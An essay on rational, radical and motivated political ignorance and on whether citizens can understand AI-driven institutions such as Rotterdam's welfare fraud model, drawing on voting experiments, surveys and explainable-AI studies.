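| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% |

When people can abstain, a member who expects exactly one other to buy a hint gains nothing by buying another. If the two hints agree, one would have been enough, and if they conflict, a coin toss decides. When voting is compulsory, the same purchase raises the group's chance of deciding correctly from 62.5 to 75 per cent, because it replaces a blind guess with a better vote. But a member who expects nobody else to buy has less reason to do so under compulsion, since the others' guesses may outvote the hint. In theory, compulsory voting can therefore raise or lower purchases, depending on the price and on what members expect each other to do.

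Großer and Seebauer found that participants in their experiment bought information more often when voting was compulsory. They see compulsory voting as a partial remedy for uninformed voting, because people who can't abstain are more willing to pay for information to avoid voting blindly.

Many participants also departed from the theory by voting without information even when they could abstain, and groups did poorly as a result. The theory is that an uninformed member who can abstain should do so, because a random vote can cancel out an informed one. In the example, if the informed members' votes favour one option by a single vote, the group is right 75 per cent of the time if the uninformed member abstains and 62.5 per cent if that member votes at random. Großer and Seebauer suggest that some may have voted to avoid being taken for free-riders, since a vote doesn't reveal whether the voter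 has paid for a hint.

Mechtenberg and Tyran, in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, also studied votes in which everyone had the same interest but learning was costly. Participants responded systematically to changes in the cost of information, as the incentive explanation requires. But they were less ignorant than standard theory predicted, which led their groups to make better decisions. Incentives seem to explain the direction of changes in learning better than the amount people learn.

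These experiments have fewer confounding factors than the British and Swiss comparisons, but they differ greatly from a national election. In a group of three where the other two members guess, one person's vote decides the result half the time. People may respond to incentives of this size without responding to the difference between a 1 in 1 million and a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. The experimenters also tell participants that the information exists, what it costs and how reliable it is, but citizens rarely know any of this about information on a government policy.

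### Ignorance that nobody chose

Several critics of rational ignorance think this last difference is crucial. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, traces the objection through the work of Stephen Bennett, Jeffrey Friedman and others. Part of the objection concerns *p*, the chance that a person's vote will decide an election. The critics argue that most people have no belief at all about this chance, so it can't be their reason for not studying. As indirect evidence, Friedman notes that most people who don't register to vote don't say it's because their vote would make no difference.

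Bennett and Friedman also object that people do not usually choose to be politically ignorant. They are busy with work and family, and it doesn't occur to them to look into most political questions. Their ignorance is "radical", meaning that they don't know what they are missing, so it is neither rational nor irrational. Anthony Evans and Friedman conclude that incentives can't reduce this kind of ignorance, because people can't be motivated to seek information without knowing what it would be worth.

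Gibbons replies that rational and radical ignorance can coexist, even in the same person. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic programme and doesn't look it up has knowingly passed up information. The same person has probably never heard of the academic debate about the Lockean proviso, John Locke's condition on when people may claim unowned resources as their property, and so can't have decided to ignore it. Gibbons conjectures that rational ignorance is more common for basic facts that people often hear mentioned, and radical ignorance for obscure ones.

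He also argues that a person can choose ignorance without estimating *p* or doing a full cost-benefit analysis. They only need to know that they could learn about politics and consistently prefer to do something else, perhaps because political news makes them anxious or because they enjoy other things more. This makes rational ignorance easier to find in real people, but it gives up much of what Downs claimed. If someone avoids the news because it is upsetting, a larger *p* might not change their mind. Avoiding knowledge because it would be unwelcome, however easy or hard it is to get, is motivated ignorance, and the return on a single vote doesn't explain it.

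His most ambitious claim is that the same ignorance can be both rational and radical. He argues that people respond to incentives without being aware of it, and that psychologists have plenty of evidence for this. Someone could then be ignorant because learning isn't worthwhile, without ever having considered whether it is.

### Can a calculation that nobody makes explain behaviour?

Downs thought that people should test a model mainly by the accuracy of its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. On this view, voters need not think about *p*, as long as they behave as if they did. But Larcinese's mixed results give little reason to be confident that voters behave this way, and it would help to know what could make them do so.

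Habit is one possible explanation for why people put little effort into learning about politics, even if they have never considered the odds that their vote will decide an election. People tend to repeat what has worked for them and drop what hasn't. A woman who chooses a mortgage carelessly and overpays may notice, and she will probably compare offers more carefully next time. If she studies hard before an election, she gets the same government as her neighbour who didn't, so neither is better or worse off for how much they studied. Over the years, both may come to put more care into mortgages than into ballots.

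This is a plausible way for the calculation to shape behaviour without anyone performing it. However, it can explain only large differences, such as the one between a private purchase and a vote. Someone who votes in 15 presidential elections, with a 1 in 1 million chance of deciding each, has about a 1 in 67,000 chance of ever casting the deciding vote. Almost nobody could learn from experience that votes count for more in New Hampshire than in Oklahoma. If people in close races do learn more, they are probably responding to something they can see, such as campaigners at the door or constant news about the contest. They may also greatly overestimate their own influence. Larcinese's argument allows for this because it depends on the chance voters perceive, which may be very different from the real one.

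Feedback can also lead people to learn the wrong things. Benz and Stutzer suggest that the reward for following politics is being able to hold one's own in conversation. If so, people will learn what their friends talk about, and those friends may reward a confident opinion as readily as a correct one.

If paying people leads them to learn more, both sides of the dispute can explain the result. Gibbons says that an offer of money for correct answers tells people that the information exists and what it is worth to them, so it can overcome radical ignorance as well as rational ignorance. Evans and Friedman agree but add that such offers are uncommon. As evidence that payment can work, Gibbons cites a survey by Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia that tested the effect of giving respondents money for correct answers or extra time to answer. An increase in correct answers under those conditions would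 show that effort matters, but not why people hadn't learned the answers before the survey. Some of the increase could also come from trying harder to remember.

A better test would make people aware of what they don't know without changing the reward for learning it. Researchers could tell a random half of a group that a piece of information exists and where to find it. If many of those people then looked it up, their earlier ignorance was probably radical, meaning they hadn't known there was something to learn. If hardly anyone did, the effort of learning or a lack of interest would better explain their ignorance.

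### People who do not know that a system exists

AI-driven institutions make radical ignorance more likely because outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI system was involved in a decision. A welfare recipient in Rotterdam who was notified of an investigation might have blamed a neighbour's tip, a routine check or bad luck, without ever considering whether the risk model was worth studying.

Her ignorance may still be partly an unconscious response to incentives, as Gibbons suggests. People who have learned that following city politics gets them nothing will miss most of what the city does, including its use of algorithms. After the city's audit office publicly criticised the system in April 2021, a resident who followed local news could have found out about it, but one who didn't probably wouldn't have. This explanation is much weaker for the earlier years, because the city had not told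 her about the system.

Customers who can switch insurers have an advantage over voters, but the same problem limits it. Gibbons discusses Somin's argument about people who can move to a city or region whose laws they prefer. These people have strong incentives to look for information, but Gibbons notes that an open-ended search may still miss facts they don't know to look for. Similarly, an insurance customer may compare prices and cover carefully but never ask whether a model has put her in a more expensive group.

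Different kinds of ignorance therefore call for different remedies. A clearer explanation of a risk model, or a quicker way to get one, can help someone who knows about the model but has decided it is too much trouble to study, but it is no use to someone who has never heard of the model. That person first needs to be told, for instance by a line in the letter announcing an investigation, that a computer-generated score played a part in the decision. The line takes a few seconds to read and gives the recipient something to ask about in her own case. She may still decide that the rest of the system isn't worth her time, and Downs's explanation then applies to her.

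## Why do some people follow politics anyway, and what do they learn?

Many people follow politics every day, even though by Downs's calculation studying it in order to vote well is almost never worth the time. For *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*, Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,393 US adults in the second half of 2025 and sorted them into four groups by what they did in public life. The most politically active group, the Mobilizers, made up only 9 per cent of adults. Another 31 per cent were Spectators, who followed national news almost as closely as the active groups did. Only 7 per cent of Spectators had contacted an elected official in the past year, and about half said they had voted in 2024.

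People who follow politics without trying to influence it must be getting something from it other than better government. That benefit also affects which facts they learn.

### Politics as a hobby

The political scientist Eitan Hersh thinks many people who follow politics are political hobbyists, meaning they follow it for entertainment or emotional satisfaction without trying to influence it. In *Politics is for Power, Not Consumption*, he describes a 2018 survey in which he asked a representative sample of Americans how much time they spent on politics in a typical day. A third said two hours or more, and four out of five of these people, or about 27 per cent of all Americans, spent none of that time on political work such as volunteering. In *College-Educated Voters Are Ruining American Politics*, published in The Atlantic, he reports that college-educated people spent 41 per cent of their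 political time on news, 26 per cent on discussion and debate, 21 per cent thinking about politics on their own, and less than 2 per cent volunteering in political organisations.

These figures are people's own estimates, and Hersh has found that such answers can be unreliable. He said in a podcast interview, Hidden Brain's *Passion Isn't Enough*, that sometimes almost half of the people who didn't vote, according to public records, tell surveys that they did. College-educated people who follow the news were especially likely to do this. They may also exaggerate their two hours. But they have at least as much reason to exaggerate their volunteering, so the finding that they do hardly any is probably more reliable.

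Hobbyists often care deeply about politics. Hersh's test is whether their emotion leads to any action or is an end in itself. At his own university, the student Democrats never got more than seven people to drive an hour to New Hampshire to canvass in the 2018 election. When the same group offered a trip there to meet the presidential candidate Pete Buttigieg, it couldn't find enough cars for everyone who wanted to go.

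He also compares two elections in Massachusetts. Turnout was very high in the 2008 presidential race, although everyone knew Barack Obama would win the state. It fell steeply 14 months later in a close Senate race that decided whether Democrats kept the 60 seats they needed to overcome a filibuster. If voters responded mainly to *p*, turnout should have risen. But special elections usually attract fewer voters, so the comparison illustrates the theory but is a weak test of it.

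Not all Spectators are hobbyists. Hersh's hobbyists tend to be older, male, white and college-educated, while the Spectators are the youngest of the four groups. Most Spectators don't describe themselves as highly interested in politics. More than half use the internet "almost constantly", and many probably come across news while doing something else, which makes it by-product information.

### Duty and lasting interest

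Hersh's father watched cable news every night and said it was a duty to be informed. Hersh pointed out that his father had already read the newspaper and listened to the radio, and concluded that he simply liked politics.

Eight in ten Americans say people have a responsibility to be informed when they vote, according to a local news report on a Pew survey, *Pew: Americans have a complicated, conflicted relationship with news* (2026). But far fewer think it highly important to follow the news regularly, and about half say they can stay informed without actively seeking news. Few people will study a risk model out of a duty they think they can meet so easily.

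Markus Prior, in *You've Either Got It or You Don't?* (2010), also found that people's interest in politics is exceptionally stable, both from year to year and over long periods. He analysed 11 surveys from four countries that had interviewed the same people repeatedly, in some cases more than 20 times. If people followed politics mainly because their vote might matter, their interest should rise and fall with the closeness of elections. Stable interest looks more like a taste, or perhaps part of how people see themselves. *The social nature of political (Dis)interest* (2024) proposes that both interest and disinterest in politics are social identities. If so, someone who thinks of herself as "not a political person" may ignore a story about government algorithms even if it takes only a minute to read.

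### Fans and expressive voters

Somin compares people who enjoy politics to sports fans, who follow a team closely although they can't affect the score. In his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online debate from 2013, he argues that "political fans" also judge evidence as sports fans do. They overvalue whatever supports their side, discuss politics mostly with people who agree with them, and choose entertaining commentators. Someone who wanted the truth would seek out opponents, who are most likely to know unfamiliar arguments.

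Jeffrey Friedman objected that sports fans ignore unwelcome evidence for fun, whereas ideologues sincerely think their opponents are obviously wrong. Somin replied in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013) that sports fans are sincere too, and will insist that a disputed call against their team was plainly a mistake. The reply is fair, but it makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because sincere bias and honest error look the same from outside. Somin suggests imagining an average voter on a small committee choosing the next president. He expects that the voter would study much harder, while Friedman's theory implies that the voter would not, but neither has run this experiment.

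The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan applied the comparison with fans to voting in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). In their theory of expressive voting, people vote for the same reason fans cheer, because expressing support is satisfying whether or not it affects the result. Suppose a proposal to help the poor would cost a voter $100 in tax, and the voter would rather keep the money. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 1,000, voting yes has an expected cost of 10 cents. A voter who gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from supporting a generous cause will therefore vote yes, and the proposal may pass even if everyone who voted for it would have refused to donate $100.

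Experiments give mixed support to the theory that people vote to express who they are. Tyran and Wagner reviewed nine papers in 2016 and found that two supported the theory, three supported it weakly and four did not support it, though they attributed this partly to the limits of the experiments. If the theory is right, voters need to know only enough to decide which side expresses who they are, not whether its policies work.

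### What followers of politics know

Pew Research Center's *Highly engaged Americans know more about politics* compares the four groups' knowledge, using a second survey from September 2025. The first two columns of this table come from the main survey.

| Group (share of adults) | Follow national news at least somewhat closely | Contacted an elected official in the past year | Know which party controls the Senate |
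|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizers (9%) | 95% | 65% | 84% |
| Connectors (28%) | 88% | 13% | 86% |
| Spectators (31%) | 84% | 7% | 73% |
| Outsiders (31%) | 41% | 3% | 59% |

Connectors are people who vote, donate to charity and join local groups but otherwise take little part in politics. They know at least as much as the Mobilizers, who are more interested in politics. Spectators follow the news nearly as closely as Connectors but know less, partly because they are younger, and younger people did worse in every group. Pew Research Center found that engagement was still linked with knowledge after allowing for age, education and political involvement, but a survey taken at one time can't show which causes the other.

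The quiz had only four questions: who controls the Senate, who controls the House, what office the state's governor holds, and what a tax on imports is called. A political fan would know these facts, since two of them are about which party is winning. Someone could answer all four correctly without knowing anything about how any government office makes decisions.

People who follow politics for pleasure learn what is dramatic, easy to talk about and flattering to their side. Hersh says hobbyists neglect state and local politics, even when they care about an issue that local government handles, because they find it "kind of boring". That neglect matters here because Rotterdam's city government scored welfare recipients. The best-informed citizens also tend to be the most partisan. Hannon (2022) finds this unsurprising, since people learn more about things they care about, as coffee lovers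 do about coffee. But their partisanship means they may not be the fairest judges of the facts they know.

### Beliefs that cost the believer nothing

The economist Bryan Caplan explains partisan bias with a theory he calls rational irrationality. He assumes that people prefer some beliefs to others, for instance because a belief is comforting or fits their self-image. The less people lose by acting on a false belief, he argues, the more irrational they let themselves be, just as they buy more of a good when its price falls.

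Suppose a shopkeeper likes to believe that foreign goods are always shoddy. If he refuses to stock them, he may lose thousands of dollars a year, which gives him a reason to check whether he is right. If he votes for a tariff that would cost him $1,000, and his vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the outcome, the belief costs him on average less than two thousandths of a cent. He can therefore consistently be less careful when he votes than when he stocks his shop. He does this by putting less effort into questioning a belief he likes, not by knowingly choosing to believe something false.

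Unlike rational ignorance, this theory predicts that errors will lean in the direction people find appealing, as they did in the Illinois welfare survey. It also explains how someone can spend two hours a day on politics and still be wrong. However, some partisans may know the right answer and give a wrong one to show support for their side. To the extent that they do, surveys overstate how much people have misled themselves. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* discusses research that interprets many biased answers as such shows of support. Others have welcomed this interpretation as good news for democracy, since people who know the truth could still act on it.

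### Reasoning to protect an identity

Dan Kahan, who studies law and psychology at Yale, thinks the reward for a false belief is often social. On a few issues, such as climate change and gun control, a person's opinion now signals which political group they belong to. An ordinary person's beliefs about the climate have no effect on it, but an opinion their group rejects could lose them friends. Kahan therefore expects people to handle evidence on these issues in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group, usually without noticing. He calls this identity-protective cognition.

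Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed some of them these made-up results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of those who used the cream, 75 per cent improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. At a glance it seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going down or up instead of a rash getting better or worse. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the right answer was that the cream or the ban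 worked.

More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics, but on the handgun ban problem numeracy helped mostly when the right answer suited the person's side. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited them than when it didn't, compared with about 25 points for less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people do the harder arithmetic only when they dislike the easy wrong answer, and that numerate people are better able to do it.

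Later studies support only part of this. Connor and colleagues ran a modified version on immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. They again found that people reasoned better about results they liked, but they did not find that more numerate people were more polarised. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand published *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. It seems fairly safe to say that partisans judge evidence unevenly, but whether skill with numbers makes this worse is much less certain.

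### When the knowledge itself is unwelcome

In *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, Williams (2020) distinguishes the time and effort needed to learn something from the possible downsides of knowing it. Downs's calculation leaves out this distinction. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test because they would rather not know the result. Such motivated ignorance can persist no matter how easy the information is to get.

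The calculation can include this. A self-interested person has reason to learn only if

*p* × *q* × *B* > *C* + *K*

where *C* is the cost of acquiring the knowledge, as before, and *K* is the cost of having it. *K* may be distress, a quarrel with friends, or pressure to do something the person would rather not do. For pleasant or entertaining facts *K* is negative, which is why hobbyists collect them.

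Suppose an AI assistant could explain a city's fraud model instantly, so that *C* is zero. For the average self-interested voter in the earlier example, the expected return is still less than two thousandths of a cent. If knowing about the model causes even one cent's worth of discomfort, that is about 600 times the expected return, and the voter is better off not asking. Williams's view that the benefits are tiny even for altruists seems too strong, since the average altruistic voter had an expected gain of $50, which could outweigh some discomfort, though for most people it wouldn't outweigh losing a friend.

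Several groups might have reasons to avoid learning about an AI-driven institution. A claimant may prefer not to find out that a model has marked her as a likely fraudster, especially if she sees no way to challenge it. A taxpayer who supports strict checks on benefits may not want to learn how many honest people those checks catch. Officials may also have a motive, since Williams notes that people sometimes stay ignorant to avoid being held responsible. A department that never measures its model's errors has fewer bad results to explain.

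He also discusses solution aversion, in which people deny a problem because they dislike the obvious remedy. Opponents of market regulation have a motive to doubt climate change, and for the same reason they might doubt that a bank's credit model discriminates. Someone who dislikes welfare investigations has a motive to find fault with models instead, and may dismiss good evidence that a particular model is accurate.

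Motives may not explain all of this ignorance. As Williams acknowledges, people also depend on others for most of what they know, and often use group membership to decide whom to trust. A person with misinformed friends can be wrong without any wish to avoid the truth. If people are wrong because of whom they trust, an AI assistant they trusted could correct them. If they don't want to know, they won't ask it, or they will ask for arguments on their own side. Some evidence supports each explanation. One study he cites found that partisans would pay to avoid reading opposing views, while another found that explaining the mechanism of climate change increased acceptance of it across the political spectrum, at least temporarily.

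A private conversation with an assistant could reduce *K* somewhat, since nobody else needs to know that a person asked. But it can't help much with a fact that is upsetting in itself, or with one the person would later have to hide from friends. When an opinion has become a sign of group loyalty, Williams recommends getting respected members of the group to dissent, so that others can accept the facts without seeming disloyal. He also recommends describing a problem separately from any particular solution.

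### Which parts of AI attract attention

If people follow public affairs as hobbyists and fans, they are likely to pay more attention to new AI models, quarrels between company leaders and predictions of catastrophe than to benefit scoring or credit decisions. The first three have characters, rivalries and suspense, which a credit model lacks. A credit model also usually affects people one at a time and in private.

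Earlier news coverage of AI also leaned towards industry. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. The study came years before people used AI assistants every day, so it can't show how coverage was divided in 2025 and 2026. A good test would be to count stories about particular public and commercial uses of AI separately from stories about the companies that build it, and then ask readers what they remember of each.

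More attention to catastrophe may be justified. If advanced AI could cause a disaster, the stake *B* is enormous, and an altruistic voter has good reason to learn about it. But hobbyists follow the subjects that excite them, and excitement is a poor guide to how much is at stake or whether a voter could do anything about it. They can still learn something useful from dramatic stories. Someone who has read that a chatbot invents facts may be quicker to ask whether the model at the benefit office makes mistakes.

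Kahan's theory also suggests why it matters whether opinions on AI are becoming badges of party membership. General worry about AI had not become one by late 2025. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in earlier surveys, but in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life, but views on regulation differ* (2025), Pew researchers reported that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. The parties differed more over regulation, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively.

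The gap in trust may have little to do with AI, since people generally trust the government more when their own party is in power, and Republicans were in power at the time. If so, the gap should reverse when the other party wins the presidency. A lasting split would be more worrying, because it would give people a reason to reject accurate information about AI systems when it came from the other party. Particular uses of AI could also divide people before AI in general does. A model for detecting welfare fraud touches on an old argument about benefits, and many people could decide whether they approve of it without learning how it works.

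### In defence of hobbyists

Hobbyists may still be useful to everyone else. Downs expected most citizens to rely on information that others had gathered, and people who enjoy following politics can supply it. Among the Spectators, 85 per cent had privately chatted about or shared news online in the past week. If someone reads about politics for two hours and tells a friend about one important story, the friend is spared nearly all the effort of finding it.

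People who follow politics as a hobby can also raise an alarm. The political scientist John Zaller has argued that citizens don't need a constant supply of news as long as something alerts them loudly when there is a problem. This requires some people to keep watching when nothing much is happening, and hobbyists will do it without pay.

If Somin is right that keen followers of politics mostly talk to people who agree with them, their warnings will seldom reach the other side, and they will raise false alarms about their opponents. They also tend to watch national politics, so a city's algorithm could run for years without any of them noticing. In Rotterdam the public criticism came from an audit office, a trade union and a civil-rights group, all doing the kind of organised work that Hersh's political hobbyists spend almost no time on.

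## Could citizens understand AI-driven institutions if they tried?

The groups that challenged Rotterdam's model had lawyers, paid time and an official audit to work from. A resident working alone might have failed to understand the model however hard she tried. Downs's argument is about people who could get the knowledge but don't find it worth the effort. In the earlier condition for studying, *p* × *q* × *B* > *C*, their *C* is too high for the expected gain. For a person who is unable to learn, *q* is zero however long she studies, so neither a larger *B* nor a smaller *C* makes any difference.

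Gibbons compares paying people to understand politics to offering them a fortune to play the drums as well as the metal drummer Tomas Haake, which most people would still fail to do. Money can get people to learn the answers to a civics exam, but it may not enable them to predict how a reform will affect a complex society. He thinks whether payment works depends more on how complex a fact is than on whether people's ignorance of it is rational or radical. Paying people to try may still be worthwhile, since it makes success a little more likely and they may learn other useful things along the way.

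Many cases involve both unwillingness and inability. A Rotterdam resident could read the list of the model's inputs in one evening and notice that it included command of Dutch. She probably couldn't repeat the journalists' experiment on gender in an evening, but she might after a year of studying statistics and programming. At $25 an hour, 1,500 hours of study would cost her $37,500. Strictly speaking, she is unwilling to do this, since a large enough reward would change her mind, though she would call it impossible. However, no amount of study would have told her whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud, because the necessary figures weren't available.

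### Secrecy, training and scale

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons AI systems are opaque: companies and governments keep them secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and machine learning is inherently hard to follow at the scale organisations use it.

When a city refuses to release a model, even a resident with a statistics degree can't analyse it, but a court can order its release. The legal route can be slow, as the journalists' long effort to get Rotterdam's files showed. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a claimant who knew that a certain answer on a form raised her score could change that answer. But this doesn't justify hiding that a model uses age, which nobody can change.

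Citizens can overcome a lack of training with effort, so Downs's argument about rational ignorance applies most directly to this barrier. Law can do little about the lack of training except through schools. Training also helps people understand many systems, since someone who has learned how decision trees work can apply that knowledge to other models.

Scale remains a problem even for an expert with all the files. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, so scoring one recipient took at most 4,500 questions. At ten seconds a question, a clerk could check a score by hand in twelve and a half hours, but would still have no clear reason for it. The effect of being a parent, for example, could be spread over hundreds of trees and depend on the answers to other questions. The journalists learned the effect of gender from their experiment, not from reading the trees. Large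 language models contain billions of adjustable numbers. At the clerk's speed, one billion steps would take more than 300 years. Even the developers can explain only parts of how such a model reaches an answer.

A law requiring institutions to use simple models could avoid this problem in some cases, whereas neither effort nor a disclosure law removes it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. Where that is true, an institution loses little by choosing a model that people can follow.

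### Systems that act on one another

Simple systems can also become hard to understand when they interact. Suppose two booksellers let programs set their prices. One program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the other charges 25 per cent more. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $20 book costs more than $1,000 after 19 rounds. Anyone could learn either rule in a few seconds, but they would need to know both to explain the price.

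Something similar could happen to a welfare recipient if a model flagged her for investigation and the office suspended her benefit while it checked. She might miss a rent payment, after which a credit model could lower her rating and a landlord's screening program could reject her. If she then moved to a cheaper neighbourhood, the move could raise her risk score on the welfare model. Someone who inspected each system separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. To discover the loop, they would have to follow people from one system to the next, using records that several organisations hold and may not be allowed to combine. A citizen couldn't get those records by studying harder, although a law could give an auditor access to them.

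Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over more economic work, that work will probably become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to competitors that don't. There is little direct evidence for these predictions so far. If they are right, a company that kept its systems understandable would be at a disadvantage unless rules required its competitors to do the same.

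### Does it help to see the model?

European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In four experiments with 3,800 Americans, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw a version with two inputs and others a version with eight. In each group, half could see the formula and half saw only the predicted price. The two versions gave the same prediction for all but one of the test flats in the first experiment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

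People who saw the formula with two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while people who saw the formula with eight inputs were the worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. Being able to predict what a rule will do is useful because it lets a claimant know when an official has misapplied it. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, so seeing its formula may not have helped claimants do this.

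On ordinary flats, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who had the version with eight inputs and saw no formula. They would have done better to follow it, since its predictions were more accurate than theirs. Seeing the formula could also do harm when the model was badly wrong. One test flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than those who couldn't.

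This result held in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse than the others, as before, but with it they did about as well.

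Participants received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for careful work, and their mistakes could have come from unwillingness to try. But the warning improved their estimates without any change in pay. They seem to have been able to spot the problem once someone pointed it out, which suggests that inattention can easily look like inability. Someone can only give such a warning if they know which cases are unusual, though, and a citizen reading about a fraud model usually doesn't know that.

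### Explanations of complex models

An institution that keeps a complex model can attach an explanation to each decision. One common method uses Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a fraud model uses only age and debts, and the average claimant scores 0.3 while one woman scores 0.8. Given only her age, the model would score her at 0.5, and given only her debts, it would score her at 0.4. Her age therefore adds 0.2 if it is included first and 0.4 if it is included after her debts. The Shapley value for her age is the average of these, 0.3. Her debts get 0.2 by the same reasoning, and the two values add up to the 0.5 difference between her score and the average.

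A model usually needs a value for every input, so it usually can't score a claimant on her age alone. Whoever writes the explanation has to fill in the other inputs, perhaps with zeros, averages, values from randomly chosen claimants, or values typical of people her age. These choices can produce different explanations of the same score, so even experts have to decide what they mean by the effect of an input before they can explain it.

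*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of a method for explaining AI outputs. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews, judging whether cases were risky with or without an explanation. No version reliably made them more accurate, but three made them more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60 per cent. The professionals were faster than the other participants on typical cases, but not reliably more accurate. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, but the company has no obvious interest in finding that explanations don't help.

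The wider evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, including wrong ones. But *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found explanations improved people's performance overall. It also cites experiments in which explanations that highlighted parts of an image helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical scans.

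Highlighting may work better because an expert can look at the marked spot and judge for herself. A caseworker who learns that age contributed 0.3 to a fraud score has nothing similar to check. She can find out whether the claimant committed fraud only through an investigation, which the score was supposed to guide.

### Thinking that one understands

Truss and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 128 people looked at charts explaining AI decisions, with and without a plain-language description written by an AI model. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the decisions better, and people are poor judges of how well they understand things.

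In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding of a device, tried to write out step by step how it worked, and then rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found the same with policies, including a carbon trading scheme. People who had to explain how a policy would work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and also took less extreme positions on it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work in 2021, people again lowered their ratings, but their positions did not become more moderate.

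The illusion of understanding makes it harder to tell unwillingness from inability. Someone who thinks she already understands how a benefit office chooses whom to investigate sees no gain in learning more, even if the information is free and easy to follow. To an observer, she seems to have decided the subject isn't worth her time.

Explanations can create the same problem. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that decided whether to raise an applicant's credit card limit. Participants mostly read the explanations correctly when these contained the information they wanted, but when it was missing, they often invented an answer without noticing. For example, one chart showed how an applicant's score would change if a single input changed. Some participants used the shape of its curve to judge how important that input was, which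 can't be inferred from the chart.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes, whether on a dashboard or through a chatbot. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells people when an explanation can't answer their question and why, then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support. So at least some of this misunderstanding comes from how institutions present information, and better presentation could reduce it. For example, a letter listing the inputs behind a Rotterdam claimant's score could add that the list doesn't show whether the score was right.

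### Was society ever simple enough?

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that modern society had already become too complicated for any citizen to understand. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he admitted that he couldn't do what democratic theory expected of a citizen, even though he spent most of his time on public affairs. If he was right, giving citizens more reason to learn wouldn't have been enough, because he already had more reason than almost anyone.

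Jeffrey Friedman, who argued that most political ignorance is radical, makes a similar case with Paul Gunn. As Gibbons describes it, they think the complexity of politics may explain ignorance better than a lack of incentives does. In their view, the effects of a policy depend on so many people and processes that nobody, however motivated, can reliably predict them. Gibbons agrees that complexity is a serious obstacle but points out that it can't explain why people don't know simple things, such as who represents them.

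If Lippmann and Friedman are right, citizens never understood the institutions that AI is now changing, including welfare offices where caseworkers made the decisions. A model is in one way easier to study than a caseworker, because researchers can rerun its past decisions with only the claimant's gender changed, as the journalists did with the Rotterdam model. This advantage depends on access to the model, and it may not extend to many models acting on one another.

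A common reply to Lippmann is that citizens can judge an institution by its results and by whether it follows proper procedures, without understanding how it works inside. Lippmann partly agreed. He thought the public could judge whether those in charge were following settled rules, and support or replace them accordingly.

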